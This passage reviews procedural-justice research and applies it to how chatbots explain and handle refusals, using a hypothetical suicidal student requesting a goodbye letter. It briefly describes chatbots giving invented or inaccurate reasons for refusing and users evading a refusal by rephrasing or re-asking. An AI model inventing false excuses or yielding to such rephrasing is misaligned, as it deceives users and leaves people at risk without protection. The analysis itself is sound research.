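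Such comparisons can be misleading, as research on another subreddit, ChangeMyView, shows. After moderators removed a comment, its author tended to break fewer rules, write less toxic comments and take part more. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) then used delays in removal to test more strictly whether the removals had caused these changes, and confirmed only the drop in rule-breaking.

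Moderators count it as a success when someone stops posting what the site forbids, but that measure can be misleading for chatbots. If a refusal taught the student to stop mentioning suicide to chatbots, a company might record an improvement while she was in more danger.

### Experiments with messages and warnings

*Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, August 2022) reports a survey of 10,487 people who had recently broken one of Twitter's rules. The researchers matched the answers with the company's records of later violations. People who felt fairly treated tended to break fewer rules over the next 90 days, but the link was tiny (−0.05). Respondents' overall sense of fairness depended more on the procedure, including how transparent and respectful it was, than on whether they agreed with the decision.

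An experiment on Facebook, which Katsaros and colleagues also describe, is better evidence of cause and effect. Researchers randomly chose some people whose posts Facebook had removed to receive a message about its rules and how it enforces them. These people were less likely to break the rules again than those who got no message. The message described the system in general, so the experiment doesn't test whether explaining a particular decision helps. It also improved behaviour without changing how Facebook made its decisions, which is the kind of easy persuasion that worries MacCoun.

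A company can also explain a rule before anyone breaks it. In *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues tested a Reddit tool that checks a post as the user writes it. For instance, in a subreddit where every title must be a question, the tool can block a title that has no question mark and tell the user why. The researchers randomly assigned 97,616 users in 33 subreddits to post with or without the tool.

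Users with the tool submitted 13% fewer posts but had 5.8% more posts still up after three days. Automatic removals fell by about a third. Users also started 5.7% fewer posts, and the tool did not make them more active in the community. By contrast, in an earlier experiment on Reddit's science forum, displaying the rules above a discussion brought in more newcomers and made their comments more likely to comply.

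A drop in posts hardly matters if the missing ones are badly formatted questions, but it could matter a great deal if a notice such as "this chatbot can't discuss suicide" led a suicidal user to say nothing. A company could instead tell users in advance that the chatbot won't help with self-harm but will keep talking and give them a crisis line. That would explain the limit with less risk of silencing them, though these experiments didn't test such a message.

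### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to most hosting services, which store what users supply, since February 2024. Article 17 requires a hosting service to give a user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" if it removes or hides their content, restricts their payments or suspends their account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms. The main exceptions are for deceptive commercial content sent in bulk and for removals ordered by the authorities.

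The table applies the main requirements to a hypothetical case in which a company blocks the student's account overnight.

| What the statement must cover | What it might tell the student |
|---|---|
| The restriction, where it applies and how long it lasts | She can't use the account anywhere until nine tomorrow morning |
| The facts behind the decision | She asked for a goodbye letter after writing that she couldn't see herself getting through the week |
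| Any use of automated tools | Software flagged the conversation, and no person has read it |
| The law or contract term, and why it applies | The company's rule on self-harm, and why her request seemed to come under it |
| Ways to challenge the decision | How to complain to the company, use an outside dispute body or go to court |

An ordinary refusal probably falls outside Article 17, because the chatbot declines to write something new and doesn't restrict what the user has supplied. Suspending an account over a user's messages is closer to what the article describes. Whether it applies would depend on whether the chatbot counts as a hosting service.

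Article 17 is a useful checklist for ending a conversation or blocking a user, since it would require a company to say how long the restriction lasts. But lawmakers designed the statement to help people contest a decision, so a company could meet every requirement in cold legal language without mentioning the student's safety. In Colquitt's terms, the statement might be high in informational justice but low in interpersonal justice.

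### Pay cuts and excuses

Some evidence comes from workplace research, in which people had more at stake than a deleted post. In a 1990 study, Jerald Greenberg compared three factories whose owner temporarily cut workers' pay by 15% at two of them. Managers at one of these two explained the reasons thoroughly and showed regret, while managers at the other explained little. Theft rose at both factories with pay cuts, but it rose less where managers had explained the cut thoroughly.

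Greenberg measured behaviour, which is an advantage over asking people how they would feel. But he tested each kind of explanation at only one plant, so other differences between the plants may have contributed to the results. The better explanation also combined facts with time and sympathy, so the study supports giving a full and considerate explanation but doesn't show how much stating the reason alone would have achieved.

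John Shaw, Eric Wild and Jason Colquitt pooled 54 samples from earlier research in a 2003 meta-analysis. People who received explanations generally felt more fairly treated and retaliated less. Explanations, like fair procedures in general, helped more when people had received bad news.

The meta-analysis also compared excuses with justifications. Decision-makers give an excuse when they accept that the outcome is bad but say circumstances forced it on them, as in "We lost our biggest customer, so we can't pay you in full." They give a justification when they accept responsibility but argue that the decision was right, as in "The cut will make the company stronger." Excuses worked better, perhaps because they leave people with nobody to blame.

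The distinction between excuses and justifications applies readily to chatbots. "I can't see how you are or check on you tomorrow" is an excuse, while "helping with this would be wrong" is a justification. Many of the reasons today's chatbots give are closer to justifications.

### How people rate chatbot refusals

The first experiments on the wording of refusals used models that are now old. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2024), Joel Wester and colleagues compared several ways of denying a request. People found brief denials more frustrating, and less useful and appropriate, than replies that informed them or redirected them to something else. This finding is mainly of historical interest, since chatbots have become much better at offering alternatives.

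In 2025 Mingqian Zheng and colleagues tested a reply more like a safe completion, in which the model gave general information but withheld details that someone could use to do harm. The 480 participants viewed these replies much more favourably than flat refusals and had less than half as many negative reactions to them. A person's motive for asking made little difference to their reaction. The study suggests that partial help matters a lot to people, but it can't separate the effect of being given a reason from the effect of getting part of what they wanted.

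The largest set of ratings comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, see two models' answers side by side and vote for the better one or a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used a classifier to sort the answers in 49,938 of these comparisons. Ethical refusals cited safety, law or morality, or declined an objectionable request without further comment. Technical refusals cited something the model lacked, such as live data. Pasch also counted disclaimers, answers that raised one of these concerns but still attempted the task.

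| Type of answer | Share of all comparisons won | Share won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | not applicable |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Voters disliked ethical refusals most, as the research on excuses would predict. The two kinds of refusal were responses to different requests, though. Users may already suspect that a model can't look up today's gold price, whereas they know it could write a rude joke. Pasch adjusted for answer length and model but didn't compare two reasons for refusing the same request.

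Ethical refusals won more often when they were longer and closer in meaning to the user's request. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher, and the same increase in similarity with one 1.6 points higher. Refusals also won somewhat more often when an automatic filter had flagged the request as harmful (11%, against 7% when it hadn't). Seventy per cent of ethical refusals answered requests the filter hadn't flagged, so much of voters' irritation may have been with refusals they thought unnecessary.

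Almost none of this evidence comes from people known to be in distress. Pasch's breakdown of harmful requests includes hate, violence and crime, but has no separate figure for self-harm. Arena voters could also see the other model's response, which must make a refusal look worse than it would on its own. Most importantly, the response people prefer isn't necessarily safe. The student might well have voted for a well-written goodbye letter over a refusal.

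### The reasons chatbots give now

Chatbots usually give a reason when they refuse. For the August 2026 taxonomy *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, researchers sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and classified the replies. The models refused 77% of the time, giving an ethical reason in 70% of these refusals and no reason in 23%. They cited company rules in 6% and a lack of ability in 1%.

The models' responses about suicide and self-harm contained more empathy and more apologies than those about other subjects. Even so, about 40% of their refusals on this subject presented the request as wrong or unacceptable. This figure comes from a small share of the 200 requests, and a language model did most of the classifying. The result is still worrying because many people who think about suicide already feel ashamed, and clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude.

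Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found a similar habit in chatbots whose refusals began with an apology and then told users what was "important" and "not appropriate". OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. Apologies can be empty, but the taxonomy shows no lasting increase in other kinds of warmth to replace them.

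The researchers studied only what the models wrote, so they can show that moral judgement is common in refusals about self-harm but not how much it hurts the people who read it.

### What a good reason contains

Based on this evidence, a good reason probably refers to the actual request, tells the user something she didn't know, and describes the limit as the chatbot's own without judging her. It should also tell her what help she can still get. In *Transparency in moderation really matters*, an online discussion of the 32-million-post study, one contributor argued that people need reasons they can act on. Another complained that "inappropriate" was too vague a label, and "unsafe" has the same problem.

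Here is the student's refusal with three different reasons. A real reply would also ask about her safety and give her a crisis line, but these examples leave that out so the reasons are easier to compare.

- **No reason:** "I can't write that letter."
- **A reason that blames the user:** "I can't write that letter. Asking for a suicide note is wrong, and you should think about what this would do to your brother."
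- **A reason about the system's limits:** "I can't write that letter. You said you couldn't see yourself getting through the week, and I can't tell from here how much danger you're in. A goodbye letter could make things worse. I can help you tell your brother how bad this week has been."

If the chatbot gives no reason, she has to guess why it refused. She may think it misunderstood her, that letters are forbidden, or that she has done something shameful. In the blaming version, the chatbot tells her more, but it accuses her of something she may not have intended and uses her brother to make her feel guilty. She may also decide she has to defend herself or leave, so this version is the most likely to end the conversation.

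The third version mentions what she wrote, so she can correct a misunderstanding, for example by saying she meant only that she was leaving for another city. Most of it is an excuse in the meta-analysis's sense, since the chatbot really can't see her or assess her properly. One sentence is a justification, but it concerns what the letter might do and doesn't judge her for asking. The version also ends with something she can accept.

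"I can't write that letter" is slightly misleading, because the model is able to write it, but its developer has decided that it shouldn't. "I won't" would be more accurate but might sound colder. Nobody appears to have tested whether people in distress prefer either wording.

### Reasons that lecture

A long explanation can come across as preaching. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) examined 11.8 million Reddit moderation notices and what the recipients did afterwards. People who received longer, more elaborate messages were more likely to break the rules again. The link was much stronger when the post was harmful or illegal (a slope of 0.90) than when the problem was with the account, such as being too new (0.19).

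Messages that explained causes were followed by less repeat rule-breaking, as were warm messages, so giving reasons may not itself be the problem. Moderators may also write longer messages to people who already seem likely to break the rules again, which Zhou and colleagues couldn't rule out. Most people in every group had no further removals, so the differences apply to a minority.

Notices from bots were followed by more compliance and less withdrawal than notices from people. Bots and people handled different problems (55% of the bots' notices concerned account issues, compared with about 15% of those from individual moderators), but the gap remained within each kind of violation. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an automatic notice feels less like a personal judgement. If they are right, a chatbot that moralises loses that advantage.

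Pasch's study counted everything in the reply towards its length, so the long refusals that its results seem to favour might have contained an alternative or practical advice as well as an explanation. The two findings are consistent if people dislike a long defence of the decision but welcome a generous offer of help. For the student, the chatbot would explain in one or two sentences why it won't write the letter, then give her as much help as she wants with her brother.

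### Reasons that mislead

If people respond better to excuses than to justifications, a company has a motive to train its chatbot to invent excuses. "I'm not able to write letters" would probably offend the student less than an honest refusal, but it is false, and she could find that out by asking for a letter to her landlord. She might then reasonably doubt the chatbot when it told her that a crisis line was confidential.

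A chatbot can also give a false reason without any such plan. In 2% of the taxonomy's test cases, a separate safety filter blocked the request before the model could answer. If a user later asked the model why, it might have no record of the filter and give a plausible guess. Even when the model itself refuses, it generates its explanation alongside or after the refusal, and that explanation may not describe what caused the refusal. A company can reduce this problem by giving the model a short, accurate account of the rule.

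Accurate reasons can also mislead if they are incomplete. Suppose a company restricts conversations about self-harm partly because it fears lawsuits, but the chatbot mentions only the student's safety. If she already suspects the legal motive, an explanation that sounds too noble may make her trust the chatbot less.

### Reasons that help people evade the rule

The more precisely a chatbot explains a refusal, the easier the refusal is to get around. In the third version, the chatbot tells the student which sentence led it to refuse. She could open a new conversation, leave that sentence out and ask for a goodbye letter to a brother who is moving abroad.

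For most moderation decisions, this risk seems worth taking. In Katsaros and colleagues' survey, nearly a third of the rule-breakers said they had thought their tweet was appropriate, and only 1.6% said they wanted to harm someone. An explanation would mostly reach people who had made a mistake or lost their temper. But someone who wants help to die has a strong motive to rephrase the request, whatever she thinks of the rule.

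A company can limit the risk by explaining the purpose of the rule without revealing how the detector works. "I won't write a goodbye letter when someone might be in danger" gives the user a reason, but no list of trigger words to avoid or threshold to stay below. The drawback is that a less specific explanation is harder to contest. When the stakes are lower, as when a chatbot declines to diagnose a rash, the company can be more exact.

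Withholding the reason wouldn't prevent evasion either. The student knows what she wrote and could probably guess which part led the chatbot to refuse. OpenAI's safety summaries might catch a second attempt in a new ChatGPT conversation, but another company's chatbot wouldn't have them. She might get her letter there by saying that her brother is moving abroad, and nothing in the conversation would suggest that she was in danger.

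## Does being heard help when the answer stays no?

An explanation tells the student why the chatbot won't write her goodbye letter, but it doesn't give her a chance to say why she wants one or what the chatbot has misunderstood. Giving her what procedural justice researchers call voice takes more than giving a reason, because the chatbot has to invite her answer and then do something with it. A company might doubt that this is worth the trouble when the answer will be no either way. Most of the evidence on this question comes from research on courts, where people tell their side to a judge and often still lose.

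### Who presents the case

Thibaut and Walker wanted to know what makes a trial seem fair. Diamond and Zeisel's review of Thibaut and Walker's 1975 book describes a series of laboratory experiments that compared the adversary trials of Britain and America with the inquisitorial trials of continental Europe. Each side gathers and presents its own evidence in an adversary trial, while the court does most of that work in an inquisitorial one.

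Menke (1990), in *Voice Content*, lists the five procedures that Thibaut, Walker and their colleagues compared.

| Procedure | Who gathers and presents the facts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | The two disputants | The disputants, if they can agree |
| Inquisitorial | The decision-maker | The decision-maker |
| Single investigator | One investigator working for the decision-maker | The decision-maker |
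| Double investigator | Two investigators working for the decision-maker, one per side | The decision-maker |
| Adversary | A representative whom each disputant picks | The decision-maker |

People liked the adversary procedure best and bargaining least, even though only bargaining lets them refuse a result. In a later study across several countries, participants thought the adversary procedure gave the decision-maker about the right amount of control and the other three gave too much, even in countries with inquisitorial courts.

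Other experiments gave the participants something to lose. *Procedure and outcome effects on reactions to adjudicated resolution of conflicts* reports one in which researchers led 111 male students to believe they had been accused of something they knew they hadn't done. The researchers then held a trial, using either a procedure that people tend to see as fair or one they don't, and announced a verdict of innocent or guilty. In *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction With Adversary and Inquisitorial Modes*, Latour (1978) tried 99 students under four procedures. Menke cites both among the studies in which fairer procedures improved people's opinion of the outcome.

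These experiments are good evidence of causation because the researchers, not the participants, chose the procedure. But an adversary trial gives a defendant an ally as well as a chance to be heard, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of voice. MacCoun also reports that adversary presentation left decision-makers with a more lopsided set of facts than an inquiry did. People who control what a decision-maker hears, including chatbot users, can leave things out.

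### Speaking after the decision is final

In an adversary trial, what people say might win them the case. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether a chance to speak helps even when it can't change the decision. They randomly assigned 179 students to three conditions in a simulated office job where the experimenter set the workload.

Some students had no say. Others could give their opinion before the decision. The experimenter described a demanding workload as tentative, asked what they thought, and then set one closer to what they wanted. A third group could give their opinion only afterwards. The experimenter told them the decision was final, said he would welcome their comments anyway, listened, and calmly repeated what he had decided.

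Students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest, those who spoke afterwards came next, and those who had no say rated it lowest. The difference between the last two groups matters most here, because the students who spoke afterwards gained nothing by it. The difference between the first two groups is harder to interpret, because the students who spoke before the decision also ended up with less work, which may have improved their opinion of the procedure.

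MacCoun adds that students who spoke after the decision also felt more in control than those who said nothing, although they had no control. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, note that people in such experiments often think their comments might still make a difference. So the students may have valued being heard for its own sake, as the relational account predicts, or they may have overestimated their influence. A chatbot user who hears "I won't write it, but tell me what's going on" could also wrongly think their reply might change the answer.

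Being invited to speak may matter more than speaking. *Action or opportunity* describes an experiment with 100 students in which the opportunity to speak predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but actually speaking didn't. A one-sentence offer to listen might therefore help even a user who is too tired to accept it or would rather not explain themselves.

Menke's own experiment suggests that being heard helps less when it can't change the result. In it, 104 students reacted to a simulated performance appraisal. They thought the procedure was fairer when their comments could affect the result, and also when the appraiser treated them considerately.

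### Defendants and a community court

In 1988, Jonathan Casper, Tom Tyler and Bonnie Fisher published an analysis of interviews with several hundred men charged with felonies in Baltimore, Detroit and Phoenix, before and after their cases ended. These men risked years in prison, so they had far more at stake than students in a laboratory study. Their satisfaction depended on more than the sentence. As MacCoun summarises this line of work, even people with long prison terms thought better of the authorities when they saw the decision-makers as honest and unbiased and the process as fair.

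Interviewing the men twice helps to rule out the possibility that they approved of everything that followed because they already trusted the courts. But the defendants weren't randomly assigned to good or bad treatment, and a man who got a sentence he found acceptable may have remembered the hearing as fairer. The study also concerns the fairness of the whole process, so it can't isolate the effect of having a say.

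People in federal arbitration can reject an award and go to trial, so researchers can study what they do as well as what they think. MacCoun reports that accepting the award correlated more strongly with how fair people thought the procedure was (0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). This evidence is also correlational, but it extends the pattern to a decision with money at stake.

An evaluation of the Red Hook Community Justice Center in Brooklyn came closer to an experiment. The court opened in 2000 with a single judge for criminal, family and housing cases, who speaks to defendants directly and often orders community service or treatment instead of jail. The National Center for State Courts published the evaluation in 2013, comparing Red Hook's defendants with similar ones at the ordinary court downtown. Red Hook's adult defendants were about 10% less likely to reoffend, and its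 juveniles about 20% less likely. The evaluators thought the most likely cause was legitimacy, the belief that an authority is entitled to decide and ought to be obeyed.

Being heard may have helped, but the comparison can't confirm it. Red Hook changed the judge's manner, the sentences and the services at once, and a defendant who avoids jail can keep his job whether or not anyone listened to him. Matching defendants on their records also can't account for differences the records don't show. The evaluation is fair evidence that the program as a whole works, but weak evidence about the effect of being heard.

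All of these people had to stay until the court had finished with them, but the student can open another chatbot in a few seconds. Menke traces the term "voice" to the economist Albert Hirschman, who contrasted it with "exit", in which a dissatisfied customer takes his business elsewhere. Research on procedural justice has mostly left exit out. Court studies therefore provide little evidence about whether hearing the student out would keep her in the conversation, which may matter more for her safety than whether she thinks the refusal was fair.

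### When a hearing makes the refusal worse

In 1979 Robert Folger and colleagues coined the term "fair process effect" for the finding that people accept a bad outcome more readily after a fair procedure. They also found the opposite, which researchers call the frustration effect. When people learned that somebody else also thought the result was unfair, some who had been allowed to speak and lost anyway were less satisfied than people who had never been asked for their view.

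Studies find the frustration effect much less often than the fair process effect, but chatbot users could easily experience it. Someone who has explained herself at length and been refused can post a screenshot and have strangers agree with her within minutes, and a second chatbot may agree too.

Voice can also raise hopes. Hildreth and colleagues asked 129 students to think of as many uses for a cardboard box as they could, and told them that the more creative half would win $5. Some students then explained why their ideas deserved to win. The researchers told the others that participants normally did this but that they were skipping that step. The students who explained their ideas were more confident of winning, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, even though only half of any group could win.

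Their greater confidence had almost no correlation with how fair they thought the contest was (0.035). So expecting to win explains little of why people value having a voice, at least in that experiment. But that expectation could make losing harder. The risk is greatest when a chatbot asks several sympathetic questions about the letter, lets the student believe it is still deciding, and then declines to write the letter.

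In this study and many like it, the researchers told the silent group that they were missing a chance to speak. MacCoun reports that voice matters less when nobody draws attention to its absence. A user whose chatbot never asks for their view may not notice, so asking could help less than it did in the experiments.

*High procedural fairness*, a paper about managers and employees, reports that when the outcome is bad, a fair procedure is much less likely to improve people's opinion of themselves and may even lower it. People can blame a careless process for a refusal, but if somebody listened carefully and still said no, they may conclude that the fault is theirs. The student, who has just failed her final year, could take a patient hearing followed by a refusal as another failure, unless the chatbot makes clear that it would give the same answer to anyone in her position.

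For some people the procedure hardly matters. MacCoun describes experiments by Linda Skitka and a colleague in which people who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought a conviction was unfair, however well the court had run the trial. A user who is certain she has a right to her letter may feel the same way about a refusal.

### Whether voice that can't change the answer is a sham

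MacCoun worries that authorities can use fair treatment to get people to accept bad outcomes. This worry applies most when nothing people say can change the answer. He connects this worry to "false consciousness", the Marxist idea that institutions keep people from seeing how badly they are treated. He also cites the sociologist Erving Goffman, who wrote about how con artists "cool out" a victim by helping him accept his loss and go home quietly.

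An insurance executive once asked MacCoun and another researcher how to make meetings between claimants and adjusters more formal, hoping that fewer people would contest their claims. Lind, Kanfer and Earley also saw a risk of misuse in their own experiment. They had told students that the decision was final, and the students still rated the procedure as fairer when they could speak. They expected a stronger effect where an authority hides that it won't use what people say.

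A chatbot company could do this without meaning to. Suppose it tests several refusals and keeps the one that produces the fewest complaints. It might well end up with a reply that invites the user to share more and then refuses in the same words as before. Complaints would fall, but the chatbot would still refuse users it should have helped.

An invitation to explain can be genuine even when the answer is fixed. The student may want somebody to know what has happened to her, and a chatbot that listens honestly provides that even if it never writes the letter. The invitation becomes a sham when it leads her to think her words could change something they can't. The chatbot can remove most of the deception by telling her plainly what won't change: "I'm not going to write the letter, whatever the reason. I'd still like to hear what happened, because it may change how I can help."

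If a chatbot refuses a request but tells the user that saying more will affect the help it gives, that has to be true. MacCoun suggests testing for false consciousness by comparing what people believe a procedure does with what it actually does. A chatbot company could take conversations in which the user said more after a refusal and have clinicians judge whether the next reply used any of it. The company could also give the same model the same request with two different explanations, one from a user who is ashamed and one from a user who is afraid of the police, and check whether the help differs. Identical replies would suggest that the model used neither explanation.

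### Appeals against content moderation

In 2020 Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios published "At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants", a large online experiment that compared several designs for appealing against automated moderation on social media with having no appeal at all. None of the designs made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or gave people a stronger sense of control, which the researchers called surprising. In their written appeals, many participants went beyond the decision to criticize the use of software, the inconsistency of the system or the idea of moderating content.

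That remark may explain why the results differ from those of Lind, Kanfer and Earley. Their students spoke to a person who was visibly listening, while someone who fills in an appeal form can't see whether anyone reads it. A chatbot is somewhere between the two, because it answers at once and can refer to what the user just said. Nobody appears to have tested which it resembles more.

An appeal can correct mistakes even if it makes nobody feel better. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) distinguishes between two purposes of contesting a decision in courts that use AI, which are to expose errors and to show respect for the person whatever the result. The experiment measured only perceptions, which have more to do with respect than with exposing errors. A company whose appeals process restores thousands of wrongly suspended accounts has a good reason to keep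 it even if its users remain cynical.

Metikoš and van Domselaar also explain why people need to know the reason for a decision in order to appeal it. A litigant who doesn't know how software profiled him can't argue that it relied on the wrong facts. A general account of how the system works won't help him much, and neither will a plausible explanation that doesn't match what the system did. If a chatbot tells the student only that her request "may violate our policies", she doesn't know what to contest.

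Article 20 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users complain free of charge, for at least six months, about decisions to remove their content or suspend their accounts. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. It must also give reasons for its answer, and suitably qualified staff must supervise that answer rather than leave it to software alone.

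This right is narrower than the right to a statement of reasons in Article 17. It covers platforms that spread users' content to the public and exempts most small companies, so it probably doesn't cover a private conversation with a chatbot. But it is hard to improve on as a description of genuine voice, because the user is told the reason for the decision, can respond, and reaches someone with the power and the duty to change it.

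### Three ways a chatbot could hear someone out

A chatbot could ask a clarifying question before it refuses. This form of voice is the most likely to change the outcome, because the chatbot hasn't answered yet. Most of the people a detector flags may be in no danger, and a question lets them explain, for example, that a goodbye letter is for colleagues. The answer could also make the chatbot more cautious, if it shows that the person is in more danger than the chatbot had assumed.

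Questions can feel like an interrogation, especially when they come in a row or read like a form. Someone who fears the police will turn up may wonder who will see her answers. Questions are easier to accept one at a time, with a brief explanation of why the chatbot is asking. It should ask only questions whose answers could change what it does next.

A chatbot can also give away the acceptable answer in how it asks a question. If it asks, "Is this because you're moving abroad?", the student learns exactly what to say. Asking "What would you like your brother to know?" avoids that hint, and the chatbot could use her answer to help her even if it still won't help with the letter.

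The chatbot can't check what a user tells it, so it shouldn't treat all answers alike. Believing someone who says things are worse than they looked does little harm. If she says she is fine, the chatbot might reasonably check whether her account also explains her earlier message. "I meant I can't face another week in this flat, so I'm moving out on Friday" explains it, but "It's just for a story" doesn't. Some people who are not at risk will fail this test and have to write their goodbye letters without help, but wrongly believing someone who is at risk could contribute to a death.

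The second form is a chance to respond after the refusal, which Lind, Kanfer and Earley's third group had. Responding will seldom get the student her letter, but it can correct a misreading and change what other help the chatbot gives. Ending the conversation removes that chance unless the chatbot first gives a warning and waits for a reply.

Users who are given a voice may argue their way past the safeguard, as the teenager in the *SAFE-Teen* example did just by asking again. That is more a failure of the chatbot than a drawback of voice, since a judge can listen to an argument three times without changing the verdict. One possible rule is that only new facts can change the answer. A determined user will invent some, so for the most dangerous requests the company has to fix the answer in advance and have the chatbot say so. The student can then stop arguing and talk about her week if she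 wants to.

The third form, a route to human review, is the only one that lets the user take the decision to somebody else. It suits decisions that last, such as a week's block on an account. A user cut off by a false alarm could have the block lifted and perhaps spare the next user the same mistake. Human review is nearly useless for the letter, because the night will be over before a reviewer has read the conversation. An appeal can't replace a crisis line that answers immediately.

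Review has a downside for the user too, because a stranger reads what may be the most private thing she has ever written. Some people would rather lose the account. The company should let her decide whether to have a review, show her which messages the reviewer will see, and tell her before she agrees whether the reviewer might contact anyone else.

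## Does respectful treatment work, and can a machine give it?

A chatbot could explain why it won't write the student's goodbye letter, let her answer, and still belittle her by its tone. Researchers have tested respectful treatment most rigorously in policing, because some forces have let them randomly assign officers to take extra care with people or carry on as usual. These trials test respect together with voice, neutrality and trustworthy motives, so they can't isolate the effect of respect. They also involve traffic stops and patrols instead of refusals, but in both cases an authority does something unwelcome and can do it well or badly.

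### A script for traffic stops

The first randomised field trial took place in Queensland, Australia, from December 2009 to June 2010. Police there breathalysed drivers at roadblocks, normally in about 20 seconds and with little conversation. *Queensland Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*, a profile on the US government site CrimeSolutions, explains that researchers randomly assigned 30 roadblocks to the usual procedure and 30 to a longer script. Officers using the script told drivers that the stop was random, explained why drink-driving worried them, asked for opinions on police work, and thanked drivers for something they had done right. The officers could use their own words as long as they covered all four elements, and a supervisor checked that they did.

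Drivers who got the longer version thought the police had treated them more fairly. They were also more satisfied, by 0.18 of a standard deviation, and reported slightly more compliance with the officer, by 0.07 (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012, *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*). A later paper on the same trial, *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy* (Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, 2013), reported that these drivers also saw the police as more legitimate.

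These effects are small, but the script took very little time. After the longer stop, 17.4% of drivers said it had changed their view of the police, compared with 12.5% after the usual stop. The survey had no question about whether their view had improved, so this difference doesn't show that the longer stop made it better.

Only 13.2% of drivers returned the survey. The rate was a little lower at the roadblocks with the longer script (about 12%, compared with 14%), so some drivers annoyed by the delay may have thrown the form away. Emma Antrobus and colleagues later checked for this bias and thought the results would still hold with a moderate amount of it.

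### The Scottish replication

Police in Scotland tried the same idea in the winter of 2013–14, with disappointing results. *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) describes the trial. The researchers matched 20 road policing units in pairs and randomly chose one from each pair to change its approach. For the first week of a Christmas road safety campaign, all the units worked as usual and gave drivers a questionnaire. The chosen units then received a list of key messages to include in every stop and a leaflet to hand out.

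Drivers' ratings of fairness and satisfaction rose over the campaign in the comparison units but not in the units with the new messages. Ratings in the latter ended up lower relative to the comparison units, by 0.19 for fairness and 0.21 for satisfaction. Neither general trust in the police nor police legitimacy changed significantly.

This trial is too weak to prove that scripted politeness backfires, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Both differences were significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers normally use. Of the drivers who received a questionnaire, 816 (6.6%) replied, and 39% of the replies came from two comparison units. An improvement in those two units alone could explain much of the difference.

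MacQueen and Bradford suggested that the extra messages could improve little, because Scottish officers already talked to drivers at length and tried to put them at ease, and most drivers gave positive answers on every measure of the stop. Drivers in Queensland, by contrast, had been getting 20 seconds of instructions. The messages may also have made the Scottish stops longer or stiffer.

To find out what had gone wrong, MacQueen and Bradford interviewed 55 officers from the units that had changed their approach. *Where did it all go wrong?* (2016) reports that officers were supposed to work the messages into their own conversation, but managers in nine of the ten units had passed the messages on as a script. Some officers refused to use it. Others tried it and gave up, including one who stopped after a week of people laughing. One officer thought thanking a driver for wearing a seat belt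 would sound "quite robotic and patronising".

Many officers also took the script as an insult to their experience. Eight regional forces had merged into one a few months earlier, morale was low, and some officers said managers now counted tickets and gave no credit for warnings. Officers may have been more abrupt with drivers as a result. In slides on the trial, MacQueen and Bradford conclude that it is hard to separate an intervention from the organisation delivering it.

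So many officers dropped the script that the trial can't show how drivers would have reacted to it. The leaflet probably wasn't the cause, because the 20 drivers who didn't remember getting one were more negative than those who did.

A chatbot doesn't feel resentment as the officers did, so that explanation doesn't apply to it, but the others do. If a chatbot answers the student with "I can't help with that", adding two sentences could improve the reply a lot, as the script did in Queensland. But if it already asks sensible questions, requiring every reply to validate her feelings, thank her for sharing and restate its reasons could make its replies worse. She would have to read the same courtesies each time to find out whether it had understood her.

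### Training instead of a script

Police forces can also teach officers the principles and let them choose their own words. *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of this approach in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly divided 120 crime hot spots, each a single residential street segment, evenly between two groups of 14 officers, who patrolled them for nine months. One group received 40 hours of training in procedural justice, including role-play. The other received half a day of training in hot-spot tactics.

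Observers rode along on 129 shifts and scored 508 interactions without knowing which officers had the longer training. Officers with that training behaved more fairly overall, by 0.39 of a standard deviation. The training seems to have reduced disrespect (0.51) more than it increased respect (0.27). The other officers' average disrespect score was about seven times as high, although the average was low in both groups.

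A company might find the same with its chatbot, and might find it easier to remove contempt than to add convincing warmth. It could start by removing any moral judgement from the chatbot's refusals about self-harm, since many chatbots' refusals contain it.

The trained officers made over 60% fewer arrests, and the police recorded 14% fewer crimes on their streets than on the comparison streets. Residents of the trained officers' streets were less likely to think the police harassed people or used too much force, but they didn't rate the police as any fairer or more legitimate.

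That could be because officers without the training still did about half of the police work on those streets. The researchers also surveyed households, and many respondents may never have spoken to a trained officer. Even so, crime fell without any detectable change in legitimacy, which fits poorly with the usual theory that fair treatment reduces crime by making people see the police as legitimate. Weisburd and colleagues say their findings don't support the theory as a whole.

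The crime result also needs some caution. Emergency calls from the public didn't fall significantly, and neither did recorded crime in the six months after the trial. With only 14 officers in each group, a few unusual officers could have greatly changed the number of arrests.

There is better evidence that training changes the officers themselves. *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors* (2025), a randomised trial with 1,854 officers in Mexico City, found improvements on every measure of procedural justice it used.

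### Whether fair treatment causes compliance

Before these trials, most of the evidence on policing came from surveys. People who say the police treat them fairly also tend to say they obey the law and cooperate with officers. In a 2017 review, the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued that such surveys can't show that fair treatment causes compliance.

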